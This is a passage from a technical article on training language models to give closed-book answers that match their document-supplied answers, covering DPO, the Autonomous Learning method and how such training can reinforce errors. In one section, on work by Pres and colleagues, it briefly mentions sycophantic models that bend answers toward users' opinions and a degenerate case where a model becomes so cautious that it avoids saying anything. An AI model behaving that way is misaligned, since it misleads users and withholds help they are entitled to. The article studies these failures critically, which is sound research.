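# Training a language model's closed-book answers to match its context-supplied answers, and how this can reinforce its errors

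## Why a model answers differently with and without the document

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The facts in that text come from the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, or from its prompt, which is the text it receives with the question. A model often answers correctly with the relevant document in its prompt and wrongly without it. A family of training methods uses this difference by taking the model's own answer with the document as a target and training the model to give the same answer without the document.

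In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, for example, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with four billion weights, which colour marked the 50th anniversary of the Super Bowl, the championship game of American football. From memory, the model correctly answered gold, but then dated the 50th Super Bowl to 2011 and, later in the same sentence, to 2022. The game took place in February 2016. With the same weights but a short passage about the game in its prompt, the model again answered gold, cited the passage's mention of a "golden anniversary", and gave no false date.

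### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the prompt

The gap holds across benchmarks. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, Zhong and colleagues measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap in words between the model's answer and a reference answer. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 15.1 from memory and 71.1 with the passage. On HotpotQA, where each question requires several facts, it scored 20.7 and 65.2. The prompts for these tests included an instruction to output only the answer. Without it, the model wrote at length, and the SQuAD scores fell to 2.2 and 22.6, because a long answer overlaps poorly with a short reference. The passage raised the SQuAD score under both prompts, but the size of the gap depends partly on the measure.

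When a model fails to answer a question from memory, it has often seen the fact in training but cannot recall it. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) studied nanochat, a family of small models whose entire pre-training text is public, using SQuAD questions whose answers appear in that text. A nanochat model with 1.9 billion weights answered 17.3% of them correctly from memory, as judged by a second model. It answered 54.0% correctly with a 200-word excerpt from its own training text in the prompt, and 73.6% with the original SQuAD passage. Accuracy from memory rose with repetition, more than doubling between answers found in one to five training documents and answers found in more than fifty.

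Much larger models have the same trouble with rarer facts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests models with questions such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). It includes only questions that have an answer in Wikipedia and that five open-weight models all got wrong from memory. Among the leading models of late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% correctly from memory and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%. On a separate set of questions, with a search engine, they scored 83.8% and 73.2%. The two sets are too different to measure how much search improved each model's score, but Claude was able to use search results despite its low score from memory.

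One reason not to rely on having the document in the prompt is that something has to find the right one first, and a wrong one reduces accuracy. When Gu and colleagues gave a nanochat model only an irrelevant passage, its accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, fell to 19.4%, from 22.6% when it answered from memory. When they put four irrelevant passages between the right one and the question, accuracy fell from 49.2% to 37.8%.

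Long documents also take a lot of computation and memory to keep in the context. The model processes the document again on every call, and the computation required for attention, the operation by which each token draws information from the others, grows with the square of the input length. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model needed more than 12 gigabytes of memory, on top of the model itself, to answer a question about a 128,000-token document. With the document's content moved into the weights, the extra memory stayed under 50 megabytes.

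A document can also supply facts newer than the model's training data. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that occurred in 2025, after their model's training data ended. Some of their test questions were direct, such as which regions the Myanmar earthquake affected, and others were indirect, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year. Retrieval is harder for the indirect questions because they name no disaster to search for, but a model with the facts in its weights might still answer them.

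Moving knowledge into the weights by ordinary fine-tuning requires a separate training run for each new body of text, and another whenever the facts change. Zhong and colleagues avoid these separate runs with a second network that reads a document and directly produces a small set of extra weights for the model. Their method raises the SQuAD score from 15.1 to 46.3, still well below the 71.1 that the model reaches by reading the passage.

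### The terms, and the DPO loss

The *closed-book answer* is the answer a model gives from memory, with only the question in its prompt. The *context-supplied answer*, sometimes called the open-book answer, is the one the same model gives when the relevant document is also in the prompt. A *pseudo-label* is a training target that a model produced and nobody checked against the truth. The term comes from work on classifiers, where D.-H. Lee used it in 2013 for a network's best guess, treated as the correct label. A context-supplied answer becomes a pseudo-label when someone trains a model on it without checking it.

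Context distillation trains the model to imitate, without the document, the outputs it gives with the document. Contrastive methods also use the closed-book answer. They form a *preference pair*, which consists of two answers to the same question, one labelled chosen, which training should make more likely, and one labelled rejected, which training should make less likely. For instance, *LLMs Could Autonomously Learn Without External Supervision* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) labels the context-supplied answer chosen and the closed-book answer rejected.

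The usual loss for such pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for a different purpose, namely training models on human judgements of which of two answers is better. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

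The prompt *x* is the question alone in closed-book training. The chosen answer is *y_w* and the rejected answer is *y_l* (w and l for winner and loser). π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability of answer *y* given prompt *x* under the model being trained, and π_ref is the same probability under the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The fraction measures how much likelier an answer has become since training began, and Δ(*y*) is its logarithm. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and 𝔼 is the average over the dataset 𝒟 of preference pairs. Training lowers the loss by raising Δ for the chosen answer relative to Δ for the rejected one.

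The constant β limits how far the trained model moves from the reference model. At the start, Δ is 0 for both answers, σ(0) is one half, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. For the loss on one pair to fall to 0.41, where σ equals two thirds, the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one must rise fourfold if β is 0.5, and 1,024-fold if β is 0.1. A small β therefore allows, and in practice encourages, very large moves.

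The formula looks arbitrary until one sees where it comes from. Rafailov and colleagues start from a standard goal in training on human feedback: earn a high reward *r*(*x*, *y*) while paying a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the reference model. The best model for that goal gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β), then divided by a constant *Z*(*x*) so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, the equation expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

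$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* then assumes, following the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another is σ of the difference between the two rewards. *Z*(*x*) depends only on the question, so it cancels in the difference. This leaves the expression inside the DPO loss, so training doesn't need a separate reward model.

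In that derivation, every label comes from a human judgement. Closed-book training replaces the person with a rule that always prefers the answer the model wrote with the document in view. The derivation still holds, because no term in the loss depends on whether either answer is true. If the preferred answer is wrong, the loss pushes the model towards it as strongly as it would towards a correct one.

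### Two things called self-consistency

Much of the literature on such training describes it as a matter of self-consistency, and the word has two quite different meanings.

Self-consistency, in the older sense, is a way of choosing an answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave a model the same prompt many times, randomly sampled different lines of reasoning, and took the most common final answer. With 40 samples per question, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method involves no training. It relies on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on a final answer more often than mistaken ones do.

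Majority voting fails when the model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes majority voting as a Monte Carlo estimate, which uses repeated random sampling to estimate the distribution of the model's answers to a prompt. More samples make the vote more likely to return the most common answer in that distribution, whether or not it is correct. If a question has two candidate answers and the model gives the wrong one 60% of the time, a vote over three samples returns the wrong answer in about 65% of cases, and a vote over 41 samples in about 90%. Accuracy did rise with the number of samples in the paper's experiments, as one would expect on tasks where the model's most common answer is usually right.

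In the newer sense, a model is self-consistent if its answers to related prompts don't contradict each other. Related prompts could be the same question reworded, or with a user's opinion or a document attached. A model can easily be self-consistent in one sense but not the other. For example, it might give the same wrong year in every closed-book sample, so that year wins any majority vote, but give a different year when a document is attached.

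### Training for agreement

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, make the case for training on self-consistency in the newer sense, and supply a general form for it. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be two related inputs and *y*₁ and *y*₂ the model's answers to them. A consistency function φ scores the four together, with higher values for answers that fit. Training then raises the expected score:

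$$\mathbb{E}_{\,y_1\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_1),\; y_2\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_2)}\left[\phi(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2)\right]$$

The simplest φ returns 0 when two answers agree and −1 when they do not. Other choices can require that one answer follow logically from another, or that two contradictory statements not both be judged true. The formula extends to any number of inputs.

Pres and colleagues mainly argue that some faults can't be seen in a single answer. A sycophantic model, one that bends its answers towards the user's opinions, may give a plausible reply in every conversation, and the fault appears only when someone compares replies to users with different opinions. They see incomplete logical generalization and confident wrong answers as the same sort of failure. They also argue that checking for consistency is practical, because judging whether two answers agree is easier than writing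 a correct one, a model can often do the judging, and the comparison often needs no external source of truth. The last property is attractive to developers who have already trained on most of the public internet's text. Pres and colleagues grant that a large enough model, trained on each input separately, can become consistent anyway where the data are broad enough, but they point out that the faults persist even though the supply of new text is running low.

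The main danger they identify is "degenerate fixed points", where a model satisfies the consistency function but gives useless answers. Their example is a model so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. For this reason, they want consistency training to run alongside another objective, in the form ℒ(θ) + λ𝔼[φ], where ℒ is an ordinary training objective tied to real data or rewards and λ sets the weight on agreement. Alternatively, they suggest using consistency training as a later refinement stage, with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

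A penalty for drifting from the original model can stop a model's answers from becoming empty, but it doesn't correct an error the original model already made confidently, because repeating that error involves no drift. An objective tied to real data can correct the error, but only if the data cover the fact in question.

In the Super Bowl example, let *x*₁ be the bare question and *x*₂ the question with the passage. The score reaches its maximum whether the closed-book answer comes to match the passage or the model learns to ignore the passage and say 2011 both times. Pres and colleagues mention one-sided updates, which hold one set of answers fixed and move the other towards it. A preference pair with the context-supplied answer as chosen has this form. Someone still has to choose which set to hold fixed, because φ doesn't determine it.

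Training holds the context-supplied answer fixed because the passage carries information from outside the model, but that information may not fully determine the answer. Gu and colleagues found that their 1.9-billion-weight model, with the SQuAD passage in its prompt, answered 73.6% of questions correctly when its training text had also contained the answer and 68.8% when it had not. They interpret this as evidence that memory contributes even when the passage is there, which is probably right, although the first group of questions may simply have been easier. Zhong and colleagues test this more directly on their own method. They edit a passage to contradict a well-known fact, such as the location of a landmark, and count how often the answer follows the edit and how often it follows memory.

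Pres and colleagues run into the same limit in one of their applications, calibration, which aims to make a model's stated confidence match how often it is right. They note that the model cannot compute the score itself, so someone has to supply the correct answers. Similarly, for factual questions in general, agreement between two answers is not evidence that either is true unless one of them draws on something outside the model.

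## Building preference pairs from one model's two answers

Training a model on its own answers works best where a program can check the answers. In mathematics, it can compare the final result with a known solution, and in programming, it can run the code. A medical textbook doesn't come with such a program, so Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking LLMs’ Self-Improvement Capacity with Autonomous Learning for Domain Adaptation*, use the textbook itself instead. The same model answers with and without the relevant passage in view, and they assume that the answer written with the passage is better. They call this method Autonomous Learning and first described it in their 2024 preprint.

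### The two stages

The method needs a chat model and a body of plain text. Ji and colleagues cut long documents into passages, of at most 512 tokens for the medical textbooks. In the first stage, open-book learning, the model reads a passage and writes a question *q* and an answer *a_o* in a single reply. The prompt tells the model not to mention the passage in the question, and not to let on in the answer that it has read one. The result looks like an ordinary exchange between a user and an assistant. Fine-tuning then drops the passage and raises the probability of the answer given only the question, with the loss

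$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{open}} = -\log P_\theta(a_o \mid q)$$

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the model generated the training examples itself. Training runs for three epochs, or passes through the data, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and produces a new set of weights, θ₁.

In the second stage, closed-book learning, the model with weights θ₁ writes new questions and answers from the passages. It then answers each question again without the passage. The prompt for this attempt tells the model that it has in-depth knowledge and should answer directly, which does little to encourage it to admit ignorance. DPO then trains new weights, θ₂, with the context-supplied answer as chosen, the closed-book answer as rejected and the first-stage model as the reference. In the DPO loss, Δ therefore measures how much more likely an answer has become since the end of the first stage.

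Nobody, and no program, checks either answer before training begins.

The second stage also runs for three epochs in batches of eight, with β at 0.01 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a fortieth of the first stage's. This β is so small that for the loss on one pair to fall from 0.69 to 0.41, the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one must rise by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Because an answer's probability is a product over all its tokens, two fifty-token answers reach that factor if the average chosen token's probability doubles and the average rejected token's halves. A loss with such a small β does very little to keep the model near θ₁, so the low learning rate and short run are probably the main reasons it stays there. On the smallest body of text, with 1,326 passages and one question for each, the second stage takes about 500 updates.

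Ji and colleagues describe the method as needing no outside annotation, but in the main experiments GPT-4 wrote examples of how to turn a document into a question and answer, 1,000 for the commonsense domain and 10,000 for the others. They later repeated three of the tests with examples that the model wrote itself after seeing a few demonstrations. Accuracy fell by 0.8 to 1.7 points but stayed above the baselines, which still used GPT-4 examples. The claim is therefore roughly right, but the support for it comes from these repeated tests rather than the main results.

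### The comparison with other training methods

Most of the experiments use Llama-2-7b-chat, a model with seven billion weights that Meta released in 2023. The tests are OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions with an accompanying list of facts; MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams in the United States and mainland China; the 2023 Chinese pharmacist licensing exam; and five sets of general questions, for which training used a million Wikipedia documents. OpenBookQA and MedQA offer four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

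The continued pre-training baseline trains the model to predict the next token of the passages. The retrieval baseline does not change the weights and instead puts four retrieved passages into the prompt. For the supervised fine-tuning baseline, GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers for some of the documents (a tenth of them, according to the preprint), and the fine-tuned model wrote the rest. Despite its name, this baseline is close to the first stage of Autonomous Learning, and it scores about the same. *Self-Tuning* (2025), another baseline, adds exercises in memorization, comprehension and self-reflection to each document.

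The closest competitor is SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced for a different situation. SPIN starts with a fine-tuned model and the dataset of prompts and good answers it was fine-tuned on. In each round, the model writes its own answer to every prompt. A loss of the same form as DPO's then favours the dataset's answer over the model's own, and the updated model writes the rejected answers for the next round. In theory, the process stops by itself once the model's answers follow the same distribution as the dataset's, because no difference is left to learn. Chen and colleagues ran four rounds on a seven-billion-weight model and raised its average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2. The first round added 2.66 points and the last added 0.19.

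The scores for Llama-2-7b-chat, as percentages of questions answered correctly, were:

| Method | Average | OpenBookQA | Wikipedia sets | MedQA (English) | MedQA (Chinese) | Pharmacist exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.9 | 35.0 | 38.4 | 30.5 | 26.2 | 19.3 |
| Retrieval | 32.4 | 38.4 | 43.2 | 26.2 | 28.4 | 26.0 |
| Continued pre-training | 36.3 | 37.0 | 40.2 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 30.4 |
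| Supervised fine-tuning | 42.4 | 42.0 | 42.4 | 33.2 | 52.4 | 41.8 |
| Self-Tuning | 44.8 | 46.0 | 43.7 | 35.1 | 54.4 | 44.7 |
| SPIN | 45.4 | 48.4 | 43.3 | 36.3 | 56.1 | 43.1 |
| Autonomous Learning | 47.9 | 53.0 | 44.6 | 37.5 | 58.2 | 46.4 |

Autonomous Learning comes first in every column, but SPIN, as tested, is a very similar method. SPIN requires a dataset of good answers, and none was available, so Ji and colleagues gave it the question-and-answer pairs from the first stage of Autonomous Learning. In both methods, the model wrote the chosen answer with the passage in view and the rejected one from memory. The main difference is that Autonomous Learning writes new questions before the second stage, while SPIN reuses the old ones. The settings may also differ, since Ji and colleagues do not report the ones they used for SPIN. The 2.5-point gap between the two averages therefore reflects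 the new questions or better tuning. The lead that both methods have over supervised fine-tuning is better evidence for contrasting the two answers.

The retrieval score also needs caution, although Ji and colleagues take it as a sign that a model that has learned a text can beat one that only looks it up. In the preprint's separate scores for the five Wikipedia sets, retrieval wins on Natural Questions (43.6 against 39.2) and TriviaQA (71.5 against 69.1). On SQuAD it scores 21.5, slightly below the untrained model's 22.3. Even small models answer most SQuAD questions correctly with the right paragraph in the prompt, so the search was probably returning the wrong ones. Ji and colleagues did not run a test with the right passage in the prompt, which would have shown how much the training narrows the gap between answering with the passage and answering from memory.

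They repeated the main comparison on two later models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 38.6 to 43.1 on English MedQA, from 78.6 to 82.9 on OpenBookQA and from 31.0 to 48.1 on the pharmacist exam. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 33.5 to 39.1 on English MedQA, from 36.8 to 54.8 on OpenBookQA and from 56.0 to 67.8 on the pharmacist exam. SPIN came second each time, 1.2 to 4.7 points behind.

Qwen's untrained score on OpenBookQA is oddly low, less than half of Llama's, although the models are of similar size and age. Perhaps Qwen often answered in a form that the scoring missed, in which case part of its 18-point gain is a gain in formatting. Ji and colleagues chose the pharmacist exam because it took place in October 2023, after the release of Llama-2, so the questions couldn't have been in that model's training data. Both later models came out in 2024, so the exam's date doesn't rule this out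 for them. All of these models are old and much weaker than current ones, which already know more of the textbook material and so have less to gain from it.

### Removing one part at a time

Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2 with parts of the method removed or reordered to find out which parts matter. The version without a reference model appears only in the preprint.

| Version | OpenBookQA | MedQA (Chinese) | MedQA (English) | Pharmacist exam |
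|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.0 | 26.2 | 30.5 | 19.3 |
| First stage only | 40.0 | 51.4 | 32.4 | 40.5 |
| Second stage only | 44.4 | 52.6 | 33.7 | 42.3 |
| Second stage, then first | 48.4 | 54.3 | 35.2 | 44.1 |
| Both stages, no rejected answers | 33.6 | 25.4 | 28.3 | 19.6 |
| Both stages, no reference model | 51.2 | 56.1 | 35.6 | 43.6 |
| Both stages in order | 53.0 | 58.2 | 37.5 | 46.4 |

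The second stage alone beats the first alone in all four tests, and the two together beat either. Reversing the order lowers scores by 2.3 to 4.6 points. One plausible reason is that after the first stage, the model has already been trained on the text, so its closed-book answers are nearly right. They are then more likely to differ from the context-supplied answers in the details it still has to learn.

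Removing the reference model lowers performance by less than three points, about what one would expect with a β of only 0.01. The reference probabilities are constants that affect training only by changing how much weight each pair gets. When β is this small, that weight stays close to one half for nearly every pair.

The row for training without rejected answers is strange. On OpenBookQA, the model scores 33.6, below the untrained model's 35.0, but that difference is seven questions out of 500, well within chance. Chance can't explain why the model also loses everything the first stage had taught it. Its score on Chinese MedQA falls from 51.4 after the first stage to 25.4, about what it would get by guessing.

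Ji and colleagues suggest overfitting as the cause. Without the rejected answer, the second stage is nearly the same as the first, so the model is repeating the first stage for too many epochs. Such overfitting does happen, but it is usually mild. Ji and colleagues' own curves for longer first-stage training level off. When Chen and colleagues ran one more epoch of plain fine-tuning on data their model had already seen, its average score fell from 58.1 to 57.2. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on correct answers alone, and its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, rose from 60.0% to 66.3%. Extra epochs did not help, but they report no collapse. The Autonomous Learning ablation also used a learning rate one-fortieth of the one that produced the first-stage gains.

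Theory makes the result even harder to explain. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the chosen answers stay fixed and the current model keeps generating the rejected ones, DPO essentially reduces to fine-tuning on the chosen answers. This is because a model's probabilities must sum to one, so the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero over answers sampled from the model itself. At the start of the second stage, the rejected answers come from the current model, so if it samples them at random, the first updates should be about the same on average with or without them. The two runs should diverge only as the rejected answers go out of date, yet they end 33 points apart on Chinese MedQA.

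So overfitting is a poor explanation. The scores are close enough to the untrained model's that they might come from a simple mistake, such as starting the run from the original weights instead of θ₁, though this is only a guess. Someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it as proof that the rejected answers are essential.

There is better evidence that models can learn from wrong answers. Hamdan and Yuret trained two copies of a model, one on correct answers and one on incorrect answers, and picked the option with the largest difference in log-probability between the copies. This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 66.3% with correct answers alone to 81.2%. Increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points. Plausible wrong answers helped most, while unrelated ones, such as "is playing the piano" for a question about chemical compounds,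 raised accuracy only to about 70%. Training on correct answers had made them more likely but barely reduced the probability of plausible wrong ones.

A closed-book answer from a model that has just studied the text is often a near miss of this kind. But Hamdan and Yuret took their wrong answers from the benchmark's answer key, so they knew every one was wrong. Their method is also limited to choosing among given options, so it can't write an answer.

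Pan and colleagues found, on more general tasks, that raising the quality of the chosen answers consistently improved the trained model, while changing the quality of the rejected answers had little effect. If that holds here, the quality of the answers written with the passage in context matters most, and Autonomous Learning never checks those answers.

### How often to write new pairs

In the main experiments, the first-stage model writes the pairs for the second stage, and they stay the same while the model changes. Ji and colleagues also tried having the current model rewrite both answers at regular intervals:

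| New pairs after | MedQA (English) | Pharmacist exam |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 37.5 | 46.4 |
| 4,096 samples | 35.2 | 44.6 |
| 16,384 samples | 36.9 | 46.3 |
| 65,536 samples | 38.3 | 47.9 |
| 131,072 samples | 36.4 | 45.6 |

Compared with keeping the pairs fixed, refreshing them every 65,536 samples improved results, but refreshing them every 4,096 made results worse. The differences are small. The best setting beats fixed pairs by about ten questions out of 1,273 on MedQA and fourteen out of 960 on the pharmacist exam, and Ji and colleagues report no repeat runs. The five settings rank in the same order on both exams, which is some reassurance that the differences are not just noise.

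Their explanation is that a model trained on a small batch of recent data overfits to it. At eight pairs per update, 4,096 samples are 512 updates. But Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, refreshed DPO pairs far more often without such harm. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and generated new answers after every 100 updates, every 10, or every one. On Math500, a set of competition problems, training on fixed pairs raised the score from 47.4% to 53.7%, while refreshing the pairs raised it to between 57.2% and 58.9%. On open-ended requests, where a separate reward model ranked the answers, refreshing at every update raised the win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 53.2% to 83.1%.

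The most important difference between the two experiments is probably how the pairs are labelled. For the mathematics problems, a program compared each answer with the known solution, and Lanchantin and colleagues drew the chosen answer from the correct ones and the rejected answer from the incorrect ones. They skipped problems that the model always got right or always got wrong. Autonomous Learning never skips a question, so as the model learns and more of its closed-book answers become right, each refresh should label more right answers as rejected. The model that writes the new chosen answers has also changed, and no one checks whether its answers are still faithful to the passage. Either effect could make frequent refreshing harmful. To distinguish them from ordinary overfitting, one would have to count the correct answers among both the chosen and the rejected after every refresh.

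### Two answers about otters

Ji and colleagues illustrate the method with two pairs from the OpenBookQA material. Both use the same one-sentence document, whose example of hunting is an otter cracking open clams with a rock.

In one pair, the model generates a question asking for an example of a hunting technique that otters use. With the document, it answers that they use rocks to crack open clams. From memory, it answers that they use rocks to trap prey, and explains that an otter will put a fish on a rock to drain the water out of it before eating. The second answer is made up, and the training rightly makes it less likely. It is also fluent and expresses no doubt, so a reader who knew nothing about otters might well believe it.

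In the other pair, the question is how otters use tools in their diet. With the document, the model again generates the answer that they crack open clams with rocks, and adds that this shows their intelligence and problem-solving skills. Its answer from memory is that otters crack open clams and other shellfish with rocks, holding the shells in their paws and slamming them against the rock. The method rejects this second answer, although it is essentially correct and more informative than the chosen one. Because the two answers agree on the main fact, the loss acts mostly on wording and on true details that the document doesn't mention. The remark about intelligence isn't in the document either, but it became part of the training target because the model added it to the context-supplied answer.

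Ji and colleagues say the pairs show progress because the closed-book answer in the second epoch fits the document better than the one in the first. But both the preprint and the published version label the correct answer "Epoch 1" and the invented one "Epoch 2". Either the labels are reversed or the example shows the opposite of what they claim. The two questions also differ, so the pairs would be weak evidence of progress in any case.

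The frequency of each kind of pair matters more, but Ji and colleagues do not report how often the rejected answer was right or the chosen answer was wrong. In a similar set-up, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) found in *Style-Debiased DPO* that about two thirds of the model's own rejected answers agreed with the reference answer on the facts. Chosen answers could also be wrong, since a seven-billion-parameter model that scores close to chance on a medical exam could easily misread a medical textbook. The rise in exam scores suggests that the chosen answers were better on average, but it can't show whether training taught the model its remaining errors or failed to correct them.

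They also tested the trained models only on the subjects used in training, so we can't tell from the published scores whether the models kept their earlier abilities. After training on more than 160,000 passages of Chinese medical text, for example, Llama-2 might have become worse at arithmetic or English conversation. Other researchers had checked for such losses with the competing methods. Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on general benchmarks and found that four rounds lowered the score on MMLU, a broad exam of 57 subjects, from 60.9 to 60.0 while raising the overall average. *Self-Tuning* reports that its method preserves previous knowledge well.

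## What the contrastive loss rewards

Llama-2's exam scores rose under Autonomous Learning even though nobody had checked the answers it trained on. To see when the same training would strengthen an error instead, we can work out which model the loss would produce if training went perfectly. The resulting formula depends only on how much the document changed the probability of each answer.

### The ideal solution

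For a given question and document, let R(*y*) be the probability that the reference model gives answer *y* from memory, and let P(*y*) be the probability that it gives *y* with the document in its prompt. Each preference pair consists of a chosen answer sampled from P and a rejected answer sampled independently from R.

Now pick any two different answers, *a* and *b*. Sampling produces a pair with *a* chosen and *b* rejected with probability P(*a*)R(*b*), and the reverse with probability P(*b*)R(*a*). Among all the pairs made of these two answers, the share with *a* as the chosen one is therefore

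$$\frac{P(a)R(b)}{P(a)R(b)+P(b)R(a)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{P(a)}{R(a)}-\log\frac{P(b)}{R(b)}\right)$$

DPO is a logistic regression that predicts this share. Its prediction is σ(β[Δ(*a*) − Δ(*b*)]), with the same Δ as in the loss. The loss is lowest when the prediction matches the true share for every two answers. That requires βΔ(*y*) to equal log(P(*y*)/R(*y*)) plus a constant that is the same for all answers, so the ideal model is

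$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,R(y)\left(\frac{P(y)}{R(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one.

Statisticians call this kind of problem density-ratio estimation. They train a classifier to tell samples of two distributions apart, and use it to estimate how much likelier each outcome is under one than under the other. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) treats DPO this way. Its Proposition 1 states that the ideal model's odds between two answers equal the reference model's odds, multiplied by the odds in the preference data raised to the power 1/β. Here the odds in the data are P(*a*)R(*b*) to P(*b*)R(*a*), and substituting them gives the formula above. The paper also proves that a family of losses that includes DPO has the same ideal solution if the model has enough capacity, so switching to another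 loss in the family may make training smoother but won't change that solution.

*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result from information theory. The paper treats the ratio of two models' probabilities, scaled to sum to one, as the information that turns one model into the other. It shows that DPO converges to the reference distribution multiplied by the preference distribution raised to the power 1/β. With pairs built from P and R, the preference distribution is proportional to P/R, which gives the same formula. "Information" here has its Bayesian sense of anything that changes the probabilities, including misleading evidence.

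Pan and colleagues derive the formula without the doubtful assumption that human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, because the way the pairs are sampled makes them follow that model exactly. They show that the formula also solves the more familiar problem of maximizing the average of log(P(*y*)/R(*y*)) over the model's answers, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are). So log(P/R) acts as the reward, which is positive for every answer that the document made more likely than it was from memory and negative for every answer it made less likely. This reward favors true answers only if the document shifts probability towards them.

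The constant β sets how strongly training acts on that reward. When β is 1, R cancels and the ideal model copies P, so it answers from memory exactly as it did with the document. When β is above 1, the ideal model falls between R and P, and when β is below 1, it overshoots P. According to Pan and colleagues, common values are between 0.03 and 0.1, which raise the ratio to a power between 10 and 33.

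### A helpful document, an ignored one and a misread one

Suppose a model answering from memory gives the correct answer with probability 0.20, one particular wrong answer with probability 0.70, and anything else with probability 0.10. With β at 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the ideal probability of each answer is proportional to P²/R. If the document raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.90 and lowers the other two to 0.05 each, the values of P²/R are 4.05, 0.0036 and 0.025. Dividing by their sum gives the correct answer a probability of 0.993. The table repeats the calculation for a document that the model ignores and for one that it misreads.

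| | Correct | Confident error | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory, before training | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Helpful document in the prompt | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| From memory, after ideal training | 0.993 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Ignored document in the prompt | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| From memory, after ideal training | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Misread document in the prompt | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
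| From memory, after ideal training | 0.045 | 0.932 | 0.023 |

When the document helps, training has the intended effect but overshoots slightly, leaving the model more confident of the fact without the document than it previously was with it.

When the model ignores the document, every ratio is 1, so there is nothing to learn and the confident error keeps its probability of 0.70. Individual pairs still change the model, since 14% of them favor the correct answer over the error and another 14% do the reverse. These changes cancel over many pairs, but if the question has only one pair, chance determines which way the model moves.

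The loss is dangerous when the model misreads the document. The misreading raised the probability of the wrong answer from 0.70 to 0.85, and training raises its closed-book probability to 0.93, higher than it was with the document in context. The probability of the correct answer falls from 0.20 to less than 0.05. Anyone who treats the model's confidence as a sign of knowledge would trust the wrong answer more after training.

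In these examples, the misread document does harm more slowly than the helpful one does good. At the start of training, the loss pushes each answer's score in proportion to P − R. If each answer's score could move freely, the log-odds of correct against wrong would rise about five times as fast with the helpful document as they would fall with the misread one. A short run therefore gets more of the benefit than of the damage, which may be one reason exam scores rise even when some targets are wrong. The speed depends on the size of the change, whether it helps or harms, so a document that turned a 0.70 correct answer into a 0.90 wrong one would do damage just as quickly.

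Overshooting also has an advantage. Suppose the document moves the model only part of the way, to a probability of 0.40 for the correct answer and 0.55 for the error. The context-supplied answer is still wrong more often than right, and so is a model that copies it. With β at 0.5, the ideal model gives the correct answer 64% of the time, because the document made that answer more likely. The loss can thus produce a better model than its own targets, as long as the document shifts probability in the right direction.

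At small β, the same property can make the ideal model favor a rare wrong answer over the correct one. In the helpful-document example, suppose the "other" answers include one that the model gives 0.1% of the time from memory and 1% of the time with the document. Its probability has grown tenfold, while the correct answer's has grown only 4.5-fold. With β at 0.1, the ideal model gives that rare answer 94% of the time. With Autonomous Learning's β of 0.01, the ideal model would almost always give whichever answer's probability had grown by the largest factor. No real run would get there, because an answer this rare hardly ever appears among the samples, but the ideal solution is still undesirable at the values of β people use.

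### Why real runs stop short

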